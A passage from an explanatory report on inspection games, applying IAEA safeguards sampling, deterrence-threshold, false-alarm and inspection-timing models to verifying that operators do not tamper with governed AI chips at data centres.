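If the smallest violation that matters is 100 altered chips, the inspector needs 23 checks to reach the deterrence threshold of 20 percent, though 22 come very close. If a single altered chip matters, the inspector needs 2,000. For a fixed share of altered chips, the size of the site has much less effect. With 1,000 altered chips among 100,000, 22 checks still give almost 20 percent.

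Nuclear inspectors often face a harder version of this problem. A spent fuel assembly from a typical power reactor holds at most about half a significant quantity of plutonium, so a state could obtain a significant quantity by taking as few as two assemblies. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of two assemblies from a storage pond of 500, an inspector would have to examine 342. The IAEA could avoid much of this work by putting cameras over the ponds and seals on material not in use.

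### When the examination misses things

With a sensitivity s below 100 percent, each altered chip has a chance s × n/N of being both examined and recognised. The formula becomes

n = (N / s) × (1 − β^(1/d)).

| Sensitivity | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 69 | 228 |
| 80% | 28 | 86 | 285 |
| 30% | 74 | 230 | 759 |

A sensitivity of 30 percent limits the detection probability to 30 percent when only one chip is altered, but when 100 are altered, the inspector can make up for low sensitivity by checking more chips.

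This holds only if the misses are independent, and they may not be, since an operator would probably alter all 100 chips by the same method. If there is a 30 percent chance that the examination can recognise that method, the detection probability cannot exceed 30 percent. Reaching the 20 percent threshold then takes 109 checks instead of 74, and reaching 50 percent is impossible.

One remedy is to use several methods in the same inspection, as the IAEA does when it combines many quick checks with a few precise measurements. A chip inspector might look at the seals on 200 chips and send 30 others to a laboratory that detects 95 percent of alterations. Even if the operator could restore the seals perfectly, the laboratory examinations would give a 25 percent chance of detection, which is above the threshold.

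The IAEA similarly warns that its verification levels describe how many items inspectors select, and that the actual probability of detection can be lower because it also depends on the measurements. For the chip operator, 228 checks meant to give a 90 percent chance of detecting tampering would give only a 50 percent chance if the checks recognized 30 percent of the tampered chips they examined.

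### Violations smaller than the goal

An inspector with a goal quantity of 100 chips may also find smaller violations, but the chance falls quickly as the number of altered chips decreases. With 228 checks and perfect sensitivity, the chance is 90 percent for 100 altered chips, 21 percent for ten and 2 percent for one. In the early 1980s the IAEA made the same point about plants where its goal was several significant quantities.

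How much this matters depends on the gain from a small violation. If the operator needs 100 unrestricted chips to do anything useful, it gains nothing by altering 50. But suppose each altered chip is worth 0.1 units, perhaps for resale, so that 100 are worth the 10 units assumed so far, and the sanction stays at 40. Then 23 checks deter tampering with 100 chips, but tampering with 50 still has an expected gain of about 0.1 units. Halving the number of altered chips lowers the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 20 to 11.1 percent, but it lowers the actual chance from 20.6 to 10.9 percent. With 25 checks, tampering is unprofitable at every scale.

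The IAEA also considered whether a state might take less than one significant quantity from each of many plants. It judged that this would be unattractive to the state because many installations and their staff would have to cooperate, and said that guarding against it would require a politically unacceptable level of inspection.

### What the formula leaves out

Random sampling works only if the operator cannot react to the selection. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. The IAEA sometimes inspects several facilities at once to prevent borrowing. Chip operators could use both methods, for example by moving intact chips into the racks that the inspector has chosen. An inspector can make this harder by choosing the sample on arrival and reading each chip's hardware identity.

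The formula also covers only declared chips. If an operator leaves 100 chips off its declaration, an inspector who samples the declared ones will never find them, however many it checks. In the early 1980s, IAEA inspectors had no right to search a state for unreported facilities, and the agency thought national intelligence services would probably notice any significant one. After undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some states, the agency began a programme in 1993 to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. For AI chips, much of the checking for completeness would have to rely on sales and shipping records.

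### Deterrence threshold or assurance standard

Two inspectors using the same sampling formula could make very different numbers of checks, depending on their goal. An inspector who aims at the deterrence threshold, which depends on the operator's gain and sanction, makes 22 checks. An inspector who aims at an assurance standard, a fixed detection probability such as 90 percent, makes 228 regardless of the operator's payoffs.

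The main argument for the threshold is that it saves inspections. If the estimates of gain and sanction are right, 22 checks make tampering unprofitable and the other 206 add no deterrence. The inspector could use those 206 at nine other sites. The threshold also lets a regulator with strong penalties inspect less, which a fixed standard does not.

But the estimates may be wrong. The IAEA said in its early booklet that it could not know how a state perceived the risk of detection, or be certain what penalties other countries would impose. Its statute allowed it to report a violation to the UN Security Council, suspend the state's membership privileges and ask for the return of material it had supplied, but it expected the reactions of individual governments to matter more. It noted that states were very reluctant to say in advance what they would do, and that collective sanctions against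 Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 had not been very effective. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA still calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", although it expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect violations.

A high fixed standard protects against such uncertainty. Rearranging the threshold condition shows the largest gain that a given detection probability deters:

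G ≤ S × p / (1 − p).

With a sanction of 40, a detection probability of 50 percent deters gains up to 40, and 90 percent deters gains up to 360. A 90 percent probability would still deter a gain of 10 if the sanction were only 1.1, but it deters no gain if the sanction is zero.

One IAEA booklet described the main value of safeguards as giving other governments evidence that a state was keeping its promise, with deterrence as a secondary purpose. Another compared the agency to an international auditor and said that deterrence was relevant in "very few cases, if any". An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, however, reported that some people had come to see timely detection and deterrence as the overriding objectives, and that others criticised this view for diminishing states' basic undertaking to accept safeguards.

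An outside government would want more checks than the threshold. Suppose it believes there is a 10 percent chance that an operator has altered 100 chips, and the inspector then finds nothing. The government should lower its estimate only to about 8 percent after 22 checks, but to 5 percent after 69 and 1 percent after 228. A government that trusted the estimates of gain and sanction would expect the operator to comply and would not need this evidence, but one that doubted them would learn very little from an inspection at the threshold.

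Another argument for a fixed standard is that it treats states equally. An international inspector that based its effort on how much each state would gain from cheating would have to announce which governments it thought were most tempted. The IAEA avoided this in the Safeguards Criteria by assuming that any state might have the facilities to turn diverted material into a weapon.

The agency has since moved away from strict uniformity. Its separate approach for each state takes account of six factors:

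- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusions the IAEA has drawn about the state
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities
- the quality of its own accounting system for nuclear material
- the IAEA's ability to use particular measures there, such as random inspections at short notice
- the state's cooperation
- the IAEA's past experience in the country

These factors concern what a state could do and how well the IAEA can check it. None is an estimate of what the state would gain by cheating, and the analysis of how it might acquire weapons material excludes judgements about its intentions. In this respect, the IAEA still works to an assurance standard, although the target now varies between states.

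An inspector may not have enough money to meet a fixed standard. The IAEA agreed with each state how many days of routine inspection each facility should receive, but it carried out only 39 percent of the total in 1979 and about 54 percent in 1981. Its safeguards budget had grown from $1.2 million in 1970 to $31 million in 1982. The agency said it still largely met its quantity goals at most of the sensitive plants by cutting back at less sensitive ones. Such an inspector falls below its announced standard without having chosen where a shortfall would do the least harm. If it also calculated the level of inspection below which cheating becomes profitable, it would at least know which cuts risk crossing that level.

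The threshold can also be misleading if it ignores the operator's other options. The IAEA wanted the risk of detection to be high enough that a government set on acquiring weapons would prefer some route other than secret diversion, such as withdrawing from the treaty with three months' notice. Suppose the chip operator could gain 6 units by openly leaving the agreement. A detection probability of 8 percent would then be enough to stop it tampering, since cheating in secret would bring it no more than 6. But the operator would leave instead of complying, so inspections would deter tampering without keeping the chips under control.

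### False alarms

So far, an operator who complies has had nothing to fear from an inspection. In practice, a seal can crack in transport or an instrument can give a wrong reading. Let α be the false-alarm rate, the probability that an inspection accuses an operator who complied, and let E be what the accusation costs that operator. An operator who complies now expects to lose α × E. It prefers compliance if

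(1 − p) × G − p × S ≤ −α × E,

which gives a new deterrence threshold:

p ≥ (G + α × E) / (G + S).

For the hypothetical operator, with α = 5 percent and E = 20, the threshold is (10 + 1) / 50, or 22 percent. To reach it when 100 chips have been altered, the inspector needs 25 checks instead of 22. If a wrongly accused operator suffered the full sanction of 40, the threshold would be 24 percent. False alarms weaken deterrence because they reduce the reward for complying. If the expected loss from false alarms equaled the sanction, an operator who complied would expect to lose as much as one caught cheating, and the threshold would be 100 percent.

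The detection probability p now means the chance that the inspector accuses a tamperer for any reason, including a false alarm on a chip the tamperer left alone. If innocent and guilty operators received the same punishment, random accusations would not deter anyone. Deterrence then depends on the difference between a tamperer's chance of punishment and a complier's.

More checks produce more false alarms. If each examined chip has a 0.1 percent chance of showing a mark that looks like tampering, an inspection of 22 chips has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, and an inspection of 228 chips has a 20 percent chance. With 228 checks, a complying operator with E = 20 expects to lose about 4 units per inspection, or 40 percent of what it could gain by cheating. The 90 percent chance of detection is still far above the 28 percent now needed to deter tampering, so the operator would not tamper,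 but it would have a good reason to refuse to join the scheme. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5 percent with 228 checks, the inspector would need an examination that wrongly flags no more than about one intact chip in 4,400.

The IAEA reduced the problem of false alarms by treating the first finding as a reason to investigate. It classed a broken or missing seal as a possible anomaly, meaning an unusual condition that might result from diversion. In the early 1980s it used a 5 percent false alarm rate only to calculate sample sizes, and it said the real rate was far lower because inspectors followed up each anomaly to rule out innocent causes. In 1982 it made almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities. Inspectors found numerous anomalies each year, most of them minor, and the agency reported that it had resolved every one. The usual causes were printing errors, problems of interpretation,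 measurement errors and instrument failures.

Following up on alarms lowers the threshold, the detection probability needed to deter tampering, but it can also let violators go. If follow-up clears nine out of ten wrongly accused chip operators, the false-alarm rate falls from 5 to 0.5 percent and the threshold from 22 to 20.2 percent. If it also accepts a false explanation from one tamperer in ten, a detection probability of 22 percent falls to 19.8 percent, which is just too low to deter.

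### Choosing a test without knowing the payoffs

A seal check gives a yes-or-no result, but other inspections produce a measurement, and the inspector has to decide how large a discrepancy justifies an alarm. The IAEA faced this decision at plants that handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, where it compares the amount that should be present with the amount inspectors measure. In the early 1980s, measurement uncertainty was generally around 1 percent. At a plant handling 800 kg of plutonium, a 1 percent error is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

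Suppose this error is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, and a state has removed 8 kg. If the inspector raises an alarm whenever more than 13.2 kg seems to be missing, the false-alarm rate is 5 percent and the chance of detecting the diversion is only 26 percent. Raising the cut-off to 18.6 kg reduces false alarms to 1 percent and detection to 9 percent. Statisticians call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a missed violation an error of the second kind. With the same measurements, an inspector can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of detection would reach 90 percent only if the state took about 23 kg.

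An inspector must therefore choose which test to use and how many false alarms to accept. In their survey, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir treat these choices as part of a game in which the operator also chooses how to cheat. They show that the inspector can choose the best test for a given false-alarm rate without knowing either side's payoffs.

If the false-alarm rate α is held fixed, the payoff of an operator who complies is also fixed, at −α × E. An operator who cheats expects G − p × (G + S), which falls as the detection probability p rises, whatever the gain G and sanction S. The inspector's payoff rises with p, because it would always rather catch a violation than miss it. Once the operator has decided to cheat, the two are therefore playing a zero-sum game over p alone, in which the values of G, S, E and the inspector's losses no longer matter. The best test has the highest detection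 probability against the form of cheating that is hardest to find.

A state might take 8 kg of nuclear material at once or spread the removal over a year in whatever pattern best hides it in the measurement errors. The inspector's best method against that pattern is to add up the accounting discrepancies for the whole year and test the total. Interim inventories do not improve the chance of detection by the end of the year. A chip inspector who compares usage records with electricity consumption each month could use the same test, if the errors behave similarly and the inspector only cares about detecting hidden computation by the end of the year.

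The choice of false-alarm rate does depend on the payoffs. Suppose hidden computation shifts the inspector's measurement by one standard deviation, as in the plutonium example, and the inspector wants the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters the hypothetical operator. With E = 20, that rate is about 3.7 percent for a sanction of 40 and about 1.4 percent for a sanction of 80. The inspector uses the same test in both cases and changes only the cut-off. With a fixed rate of 1 percent, the inspector would detect this cheating 9 percent of the time, too rarely to deter the operator at either sanction.

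This division of labour suits an agency like the IAEA. Its statisticians can design the test from technical data, such as measurement errors and the number of items, and governments can choose the acceptable rate of false alarms. Governments don't have to agree on what a state would gain from a bomb, although their choice of rate implicitly depends on it.

The result depends on the inspector caring only about whether it detects the violation, not when. Avenhaus and Okada studied a game in which the inspector and operator repeat the test indefinitely and give less weight to later payoffs. The relevant quantities are then the average run lengths, which are the average times until an alarm when the operator complies and when it cheats. If a monthly inspection has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and a 22 percent chance of detecting a violation, and each month's result is independent, an operator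 that complies is falsely accused every 20 months on average. One that cheats continuously is caught after about four and a half months on average. If the cheating operator needs only three months to finish a forbidden training run, it has a 47 percent chance of finishing without being caught.

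## 1990–2011: dividing inspectors among many sites

The sampling formulas of the 1970s and 1980s covered only declared plants. Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections of its declared facilities while secretly building an extensive weapons programme. The programme's exposure after the 1991 Gulf War raised doubts about the agency's competence. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

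Avenhaus and colleagues date a third phase of inspection games from 1985 and link it to these perceived failures and to three agreements with far-reaching verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe limited tanks and other heavy weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened private chemical plants to inspectors.

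Inspectors now had far more places to visit. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reported that the IAEA seemed to be winning political support for its wider responsibilities, but that its member states had not given it enough money to meet them without harming its other safeguards work.

Effort at declared sites can be wasted if an operator has another way to cheat. Suppose an inspector has a 45 percent chance of detecting tampering at a declared data centre, but only a 5 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster of chips. An operator who gains 10 by cheating and loses 40 if caught would hide a cluster, and doubling the checks at the declared site would not change this. *IAEA safeguards and detection of undeclared nuclear activities*, by a researcher at the Netherlands Energy Research Foundation, accordingly called for the agency to have a detection probability for undeclared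 activities too.

### Two sites and ten inspector-days

Rudolf Avenhaus and Marc Kilgour studied how an inspector should divide a fixed amount of staff, equipment or time. They wrote a report for Canada's foreign ministry, Kilgour and Avenhaus (1994), *The optimal distribution of IAEA inspection effort*, and published their main result in a journal article, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*.

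In their model, one inspector faces two independent operators, and an inspection can miss a violation. A detection function gives the probability of finding a violation at a site after x days of inspection. More days always raise this probability, but the best way to divide them depends on whether each additional day raises it by more or less than the day before.

If each additional day of inspection adds less than the one before (a concave function), the inspector should spread its effort over both operators in a fixed, predictable way. If each additional day adds more (a convex function), it should choose one operator at random and put all its effort there.

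The table shows both cases for two sites and ten inspector-days.

| Detection probability after x days | Five days at each site | Ten days at one site chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| (x/10)², increasing returns | 25% at each site | 50% at each site |
| √(x/10), diminishing returns | 71% at each site | 50% at each site |

The random choice gives a 50 percent chance of detection in both rows, because each site has an even chance of a ten-day inspection, which always finds the violation. An even split gives (5/10)², or 25 percent, in the first row and √(5/10), or 71 percent, in the second. With increasing returns, the second five days at a site add 75 percentage points, so an inspector who leaves after five days misses most of the benefit. With diminishing returns, the second five days add only 29 points and would do more good at the other site. If detection rose in proportion to effort,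 both methods would give 50 percent.

Avenhaus and Kilgour also asked how much inspection effort would deter every violation. If a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter each operator, and returns to effort are increasing, the inspector needs 6.3 days in total when it spends them all at one randomly chosen site and 8.9 days when it splits them evenly between the two sites. With diminishing returns, it needs 1.6 days when it chooses one site at random and 0.8 days when it splits them.

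Random inspections deter operators only while they do not know which sites have been chosen. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the example of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In its model, inspectors should check a passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, so that travelling without a ticket costs as much on average as buying one. Enough passengers then cheat that the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich's actual inspection rate roughly matched the recommended one, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus thought one reason was that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they started checking tickets. A chip operator who learns from a visa application or a hotel booking that inspectors are coming has the same advantage.

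### The detection curve at a data centre

Checking governed chips has both increasing and diminishing returns. Inspectors must first travel, pass the data centre's security and find the right machines. The days this takes add nothing to the chance of finding tampering, so returns increase at the start. Once inspectors begin sampling, each additional chip adds less to that chance, so returns diminish.

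Suppose two operators each hold 10,000 chips, and the inspector wants to find 100 altered ones. Getting access to either site takes two days. The inspector can then check 20 chips a day and recognises every altered chip it examines. These numbers are invented, but other numbers would give a similar pattern.

| Inspector-days in total | Detection at each site, days split evenly | Detection at each site, one site chosen at random |
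|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18% | 28% |
| 8 | 33% | 35% |
| 10 | 45% | 40% |
| 14 | 63% | 46% |

With six days, an even split leaves one working day at each site and falls short of the 20 percent threshold, while a random choice exceeds it. Above about eight and a half days, the even split is better. An inspector should therefore concentrate the days when there are few per site and spread them when there are many.

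When there are too many sites to visit them all properly, the inspector should choose the visit length that gives the highest chance of detection per day. Here that is about six days, which gives a 55 percent chance. Splitting ten days evenly among five data centres would allow two days at each, which is too little time to check any chips. With twelve days, inspectors could spend six days at each of two centres chosen at random, and tampering at any one of the five would have a 22 percent chance of being detected.

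Reducing the time inspectors need to gain access can improve detection more than hiring more inspectors. If inspectors had standing clearance and could start work on arrival, ten days split evenly among the five centres would give a 33 percent chance of detection at each one. Remote checks, such as those in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, take almost no access time, so an inspector has no reason to limit them to randomly chosen sites.

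### Sites with different temptations

The two operators discussed so far had the same threshold. Avenhaus reports that when sites differ, inspectors must put more effort where cheating is more profitable, and that the remaining cheating is concentrated there too.

*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) models a single operator that controls several sites and can fully violate the rule at no more than one. Each inspector-day at a site lowers the operator's expected payoff from cheating there by a fixed amount. The inspector deters cheating at a site by spending enough days there to bring that payoff to zero, and it deters cheating altogether if it has enough days to do this at every site.

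Suppose the operator has three data centres, where it could gain 20, 10 and 5 by tampering. The sanction is 40 everywhere, and each inspector-day adds 10 percentage points to the chance of detection. Deterring tampering requires a detection chance of 33.3, 20 and 11.1 percent respectively, so the inspector needs 3.3, 2 and 1.1 days, or 6.4 in total.

An inspector with only three days should spend 2.3 at the first site, 0.7 at the second and none at the third. This leaves the operator an expected gain of about 6.4 at either of the first two. The operator could gain only 5 at the third even without inspections, so days spent there would be wasted.

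More resources can even make the inspector worse off. Suppose, as before, that the inspector loses 50 if tampering goes undetected and nothing if it is detected. The table shows the inspector's expected loss in equilibrium when it cannot commit to a policy in advance.

| Inspector-days | Where the operator tampers | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Always at the first site | 42 |
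| 2 | Equally often at the first and second sites | 45 |
| 6 | Equally often at all three sites | 40 |
| 6.5 | Nowhere | 0 |

With 1.6 days, the inspector puts all its effort into the site where the operator always tampers. With two days, the second site becomes as attractive to the operator as the first, so half the tampering moves there, though the inspector hardly visits it. Deutsch and colleagues call this a variant of the Braess paradox, in which adding a road to a network can slow everyone's journey. An inspector that could commit to its allocation would avoid the problem by announcing that it would leave the extra 0.4 days unused.

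The last two rows matter more for a regulator's budget, because six days of inspection reduce the loss by only a fifth, while another half day eliminates it. A regulator limited to six days could also eliminate the loss by raising the sanction from 40 to 45, which lowers the inspection time needed to 5.9 days.

Other researchers extended these models to more operators and more realistic inspections. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) gives a method for assigning staff to suspect facilities in several countries. Deutsch, Golany and Rothblum (2011), in *Determining all Nash equilibria in a (bi-linear) inspection game*, found every equilibrium for one agency facing many operators. Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, combined a game with a simulation of violations at a uranium enrichment plant to divide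 a limited budget within and among facilities.

McCann and Dahan (2025) point out in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* that the usual models of random allocation treat all inspection resources as identical and assume complete information. Such models cannot help an inspector decide what to buy. A chip regulator would have to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on more visiting inspectors or on a laboratory that can open chips, without knowing exactly what each operator stands to gain from tampering.

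### Dividing inspections among states

Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, applied the deterrence condition to whole countries. They wanted a rational way to divide routine inspections among the states under a treaty, mainly the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would satisfy the conditions for deterring each state from breaking the rules. They modelled the problem as a game with many players, and chose a formal, quantified method because the treaty's original conception stressed objectivity.

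Two invented states show why the choice of rule matters. State A has 100,000 governed chips and a threshold of 20 percent. State B has 10,000 chips, but its gain from tampering equals the sanction, so its threshold is 50 percent. The inspector wants to detect tampering with 100 chips in either state and can check 294 chips across the two states.

| How the inspector divides 294 checks | State A (needs 20%) | State B (needs 50%) |
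|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of chips | 267 checks, 23% | 27 checks, 24% |
| Equally | 147 checks, 14% | 147 checks, 77% |
| By deterrence threshold | 224 checks, 20% | 70 checks, 50% |

Only the last rule deters both states. Dividing the checks by chip count does not deter State B, and dividing them equally does not deter State A. An inspector unwilling to judge each state's incentives could apply a 50 percent standard to both, but this would take about 760 checks, 2.6 times as many.

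### The dispute over the state-level approach

In its separate approach for each state, the IAEA weighs capabilities but not intentions, while a deterrence calculation requires both. Such a calculation also treats states unequally. State B has a tenth of State A's chips but receives almost a third as many checks because it is judged more tempted to cheat, and it could fairly ask who made that judgment.

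Avenhaus wrote that arms-control officials, administrators and political scientists had often criticised game theorists for assuming that a state might break a treaty it had ratified. He replied that to show that compliance is the best choice, one has to work out what happens to a state that deviates. His reply justifies assuming that any state might cheat, as the IAEA did when it applied the same criteria everywhere, but not that one state is more likely to cheat than another.

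Inspections based on a country's capability are easier to defend, because the country can check and contest a claim that it has, for example, an enrichment plant. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016) shows how to include such facts in a game. It maps the routes by which a state could acquire a weapon or the material for one, and treats each route as one of the state's possible strategies. An analyst can do much of this mapping from engineering knowledge, but still has to judge how attractive each route would be.

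Estimates of incentives are harder to check. They depend on a government's fear of its neighbours, its alliances and how it expects others to react, and a state has good reason to appear less tempted than it is. Its allies may also press the inspector for a lower rating. If the inspector wrongly gave State B a threshold of 20 percent, it would make 23 checks instead of 70, and the chance of detection would be only 21 percent.

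Leaving incentives out still requires judgement. Canty and Avenhaus (1996), in *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities*, derived the best probability of inspecting each location within a state, but their solution starts from a subjective assessment of how important each location is. Technical facts also do not settle how to divide work between field inspections and analysis at headquarters. *How Much is Enough?*, which applies search theory to undeclared activities, describes that balance as unresolved under the state-level approach.

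The Chemical Weapons Convention is meant to combine judgement with safeguards against singling states out. For a broad class of chemical plants, its inspectorate chooses sites at random, with weights for geographical balance, what it knows about each plant and proposals from member states. Member states argued for years about how to apply the weights. The treaty also limits these inspections to two a year at any one site, and to three plus 5 percent of the plants in each country.

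These limits protect a country from harassment, but they also affect deterrence. A country with 20 plants can receive four visits a year, one for every five plants, while a country with 200 can receive 13, or about one for every 15. A government that needed only one plant to cheat would face a much smaller risk of inspection there if it had 200 plants. Avenhaus and Kilgour concluded that limiting in advance how inspections are distributed can make them significantly less efficient. In the example with increasing returns, requiring equal time at both sites would raise the effort needed for deterrence by about 40 percent, from 6.3 days to 8.9.

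## 2005–2025: random timing against fixed schedules

Once an inspector has decided how many visits each site should get, it has to choose the dates. The choice between surprise and announced visits depends mainly on how long evidence of tampering lasts. Surprise visits are harder to arrange, and for some kinds of tampering a visit on an announced date works better.

### Playing for time

If an alteration leaves a permanent mark that the next inspection is certain to reveal, such as a broken enclosure, the operator cannot avoid detection. It can still choose when to start, so it gains whatever time it has before the next inspection. For example, a thorough inspection might take place at the end of every year, and the inspector might be able to make only one extra visit in between. If the operator knows that the extra visit will come on 30 June, it can tamper on 1 January or 1 July and have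 six months either way.

In 1982, Diamond worked out how much an inspector could shorten this delay by keeping the date secret. He was writing about equipment that fails unnoticed, and Avenhaus and Krieger apply his model to nuclear safeguards. Measure time in years, and suppose the operator considers postponing its start by a day. It loses a day of tampering, whichever inspection eventually ends it. But if the secret visit happens to fall on that day, the operator has missed it and is safe until the end of the year. At time s, that is worth 1 − s. The inspector leaves the operator with no favourable date if the loss and the expected gain are equal. With q(s) as the probability density of a visit at time s, this means

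q(s) × (1 − s) = 1, which gives q(s) = 1 / (1 − s).

The chance of a visit therefore rises from day to day. The probabilities add up to 1 at s = 1 − 1/e, or 0.632 of the year, around 19 August. The inspector never visits after that, because the year-end inspection is close enough. The operator's expected delay falls from six months to 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months. To pick the date, the inspector draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and visits at time 1 − e^(−U).

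Inspectors can rarely visit whenever they like. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) solves the same problem for a limited number of possible dates. If the visit is possible only at the end of March, June or September, the inspector should choose these dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the expected delay is 5.5 months. With twelve evenly spaced dates it is 4.7 months, so a dozen options provide most of the benefit of being able to visit at any time.

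The advantage of secrecy grows with the number of extra visits.

| Extra visits per year | Expected delay, fixed dates | Expected delay, secret dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4.0 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3.0 months | 1.8 months |

With k extra visits, fixed dates give a detection delay of 1/(k + 1) years. Diamond showed that secret dates reduce it to almost exactly 1/(2k + 2/3) years, so three extra visits on secret dates shorten the delay as much as nearly six on fixed dates.

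His solution for two or more visits sets all the dates with a single random draw, so an operator who noticed the first visit could calculate the dates of the rest. With two visits, the first falls before early June and the second between early June and mid-October. The schedule works only if the operator decides in advance when to start tampering or cannot tell when an inspection has happened. A remote check might go unnoticed, but a data centre will notice people examining its chips.

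### Operators who watch for the inspector

Avenhaus and Canty published a game in 2005 in which the operator notices when the extra visit happens. At the start of the year, the operator can tamper at once or wait until after the visit. Suppose the inspector picks the date at random, and the average date is m, as a fraction of the year. The expected delay before detection is then m if the operator tampers at once and 1 − m if the operator waits. An operator who chooses between the two by coin toss can expect a delay of half a year whatever the inspector does. The inspector can hold the expected delay to half a year by announcing a visit on 30 June. A secret date with the same average works equally well, but no secret date works better.

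Secrecy also helps less when the examination often misses tampering. Suppose the extra visit finds an alteration with probability s, the sensitivity, while the year-end inspection still finds everything. The best announced date is s/(1 + s) of the way through the year, and the expected delay is 1/(1 + s) years. If the operator cannot see the visit, the best secret date gives an expected delay of e^(−s) years.

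| Sensitivity of the extra visit | Announced date | Secret date the operator cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 5.4 months |
| 30% | 9.2 months | 8.9 months |

With a sensitivity of 30 percent, keeping the inspection date secret saves about ten days. Raising the sensitivity to 80 percent saves two and a half months, even if everyone knows the date.

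These delays determine whether the operator tampers at all. Suppose it earns a steady income from tampering, and when caught it keeps what it has earned but pays a penalty of 40. With a perfectly sensitive visit on 30 June, tampering is unprofitable if it earns less than 80 a year, because six months would bring in less than 40. A secret and unobservable visit raises this limit to 109, so secrecy affects deterrence only if the income is between 80 and 109 a year.

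An inspector with several sites can announce the dates of visits and keep the places secret. Avenhaus and Krieger consider an operator who controls several facilities and tampers at one of them. Suppose the operator has five data centres, all thoroughly inspected at the end of the year, and the inspector can make three extra visits. If the operator knew which three centres would be visited, it would tamper at one of the other two and go undetected for a full year. The inspector can instead announce visits 1.5, 3 and 4.5 months into the year and choose one of the five centres by lot on each date. The expected delay before detection is then 7.5 months. With five extra visits it is six months, the same as if the inspector visited all five centres on 30 June.

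### Lasting and reversible evidence

All of this assumes that a visit reveals earlier tampering. Suppose instead that the operator can undo it without a trace, for example by restoring the original firmware, and needs the altered chips for only three months. If the inspector comes once a year on a fixed date, the operator starts the day after a visit, finishes well before the next one, and is never caught.

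One random inspection date in each calendar year is not much better than a fixed schedule, because an operator who is watching can wait until the visit is over and then tamper, as in Dresher's game. In three years out of four, the visit comes early enough to leave at least three months with no risk of inspection.

The inspector can avoid this by giving every day the same small chance of a visit, regardless of when the last one was. Mathematicians call this a Poisson process. At an average rate of λ visits a year, the chance of no visit during a period of w years is e^(−λw). With one visit a year and tampering that lasts three months, the chance of catching it is

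1 − e^(−0.25) = 22 percent.

This is just above the hypothetical operator's 20 percent threshold. The same number of inspector-days deters tampering if the dates are random but not if they are fixed.

The ranking reverses when the evidence is permanent. Annual visits on a fixed date always find the broken enclosure within a year. Random visits at the same average rate find it within a year with probability 1 − e^(−1), or only 63 percent, because the gap between two visits is sometimes longer than a year. If the operator tampers just after a visit, the average delay before detection is a year in both cases.

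The two cases differ in how long the evidence lasts compared with the gap between visits. A fixed schedule catches all tampering whose evidence outlasts the gap, but it can miss the rest. Random visits always have some chance of catching tampering but are never certain to. The table shows how many visits a year an inspector needs to catch tampering that lasts three months.

| Detection probability wanted | Random visits | Fixed visits |
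|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | just over 4 |
| 50% | 2.8 | just over 4 |
| 90% | 9.2 | just over 4 |

Random visits are cheaper than fixed visits up to a detection probability of 63 percent, and fixed visits are cheaper above it. An inspector who needs only a 20 percent chance of detection to deter tampering should therefore prefer random visits, while one who must meet a 90 percent assurance standard should prefer a fixed schedule. The same calculation applies to permanent evidence if a finding is useful only within three months.

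If the inspector knows how long the tampering must last, combining random timing with a fixed schedule works better than either alone. The inspector can set possible dates slightly less than three months apart and draw lots on each date to decide whether to visit. Any three-month violation then includes at least one of the dates, so the probability of detection is at least the probability of a visit on each date. A 20 percent chance takes about 0.8 visits a year, and a 90 percent chance about 3.6. However, an operator who needs only two months can tamper between two dates and avoid detection, whereas fully random visits at a rate of 0.9 a year would still have a 14 percent chance of catching it.

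An operator can move a chip to a forbidden building and bring it back, or alter its firmware and then restore it. Chip designers can make some reversible tampering leave permanent evidence, for instance with a counter that records every firmware change and cannot run backwards. But an operator can hide that evidence by swapping the altered chip for an intact one before the visit, unless the inspector has a list of hardware identities from the previous visit and can ask where the missing chip has gone.

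### Deterring violations and learning about them

Economists have studied the same choice for regulators of firms. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality switches between high and low over time. The firm's hidden effort makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it. The regulator learns the quality only by paying for an inspection, and it publishes the result. The model has no fines, but the firm wants a good result because its income depends on what the public believes about its quality.

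If the regulator's main aim is to make the firm work hard, the cheapest policy is random inspections at a constant rate. A firm that knows no inspector will come for six months has little reason to make an effort now, and a constant rate never gives it that assurance. If the regulator mainly wants to know the firm's quality, for example to prevent accidents, it should inspect at regular intervals, because it would learn very little from a second visit a week after the first.

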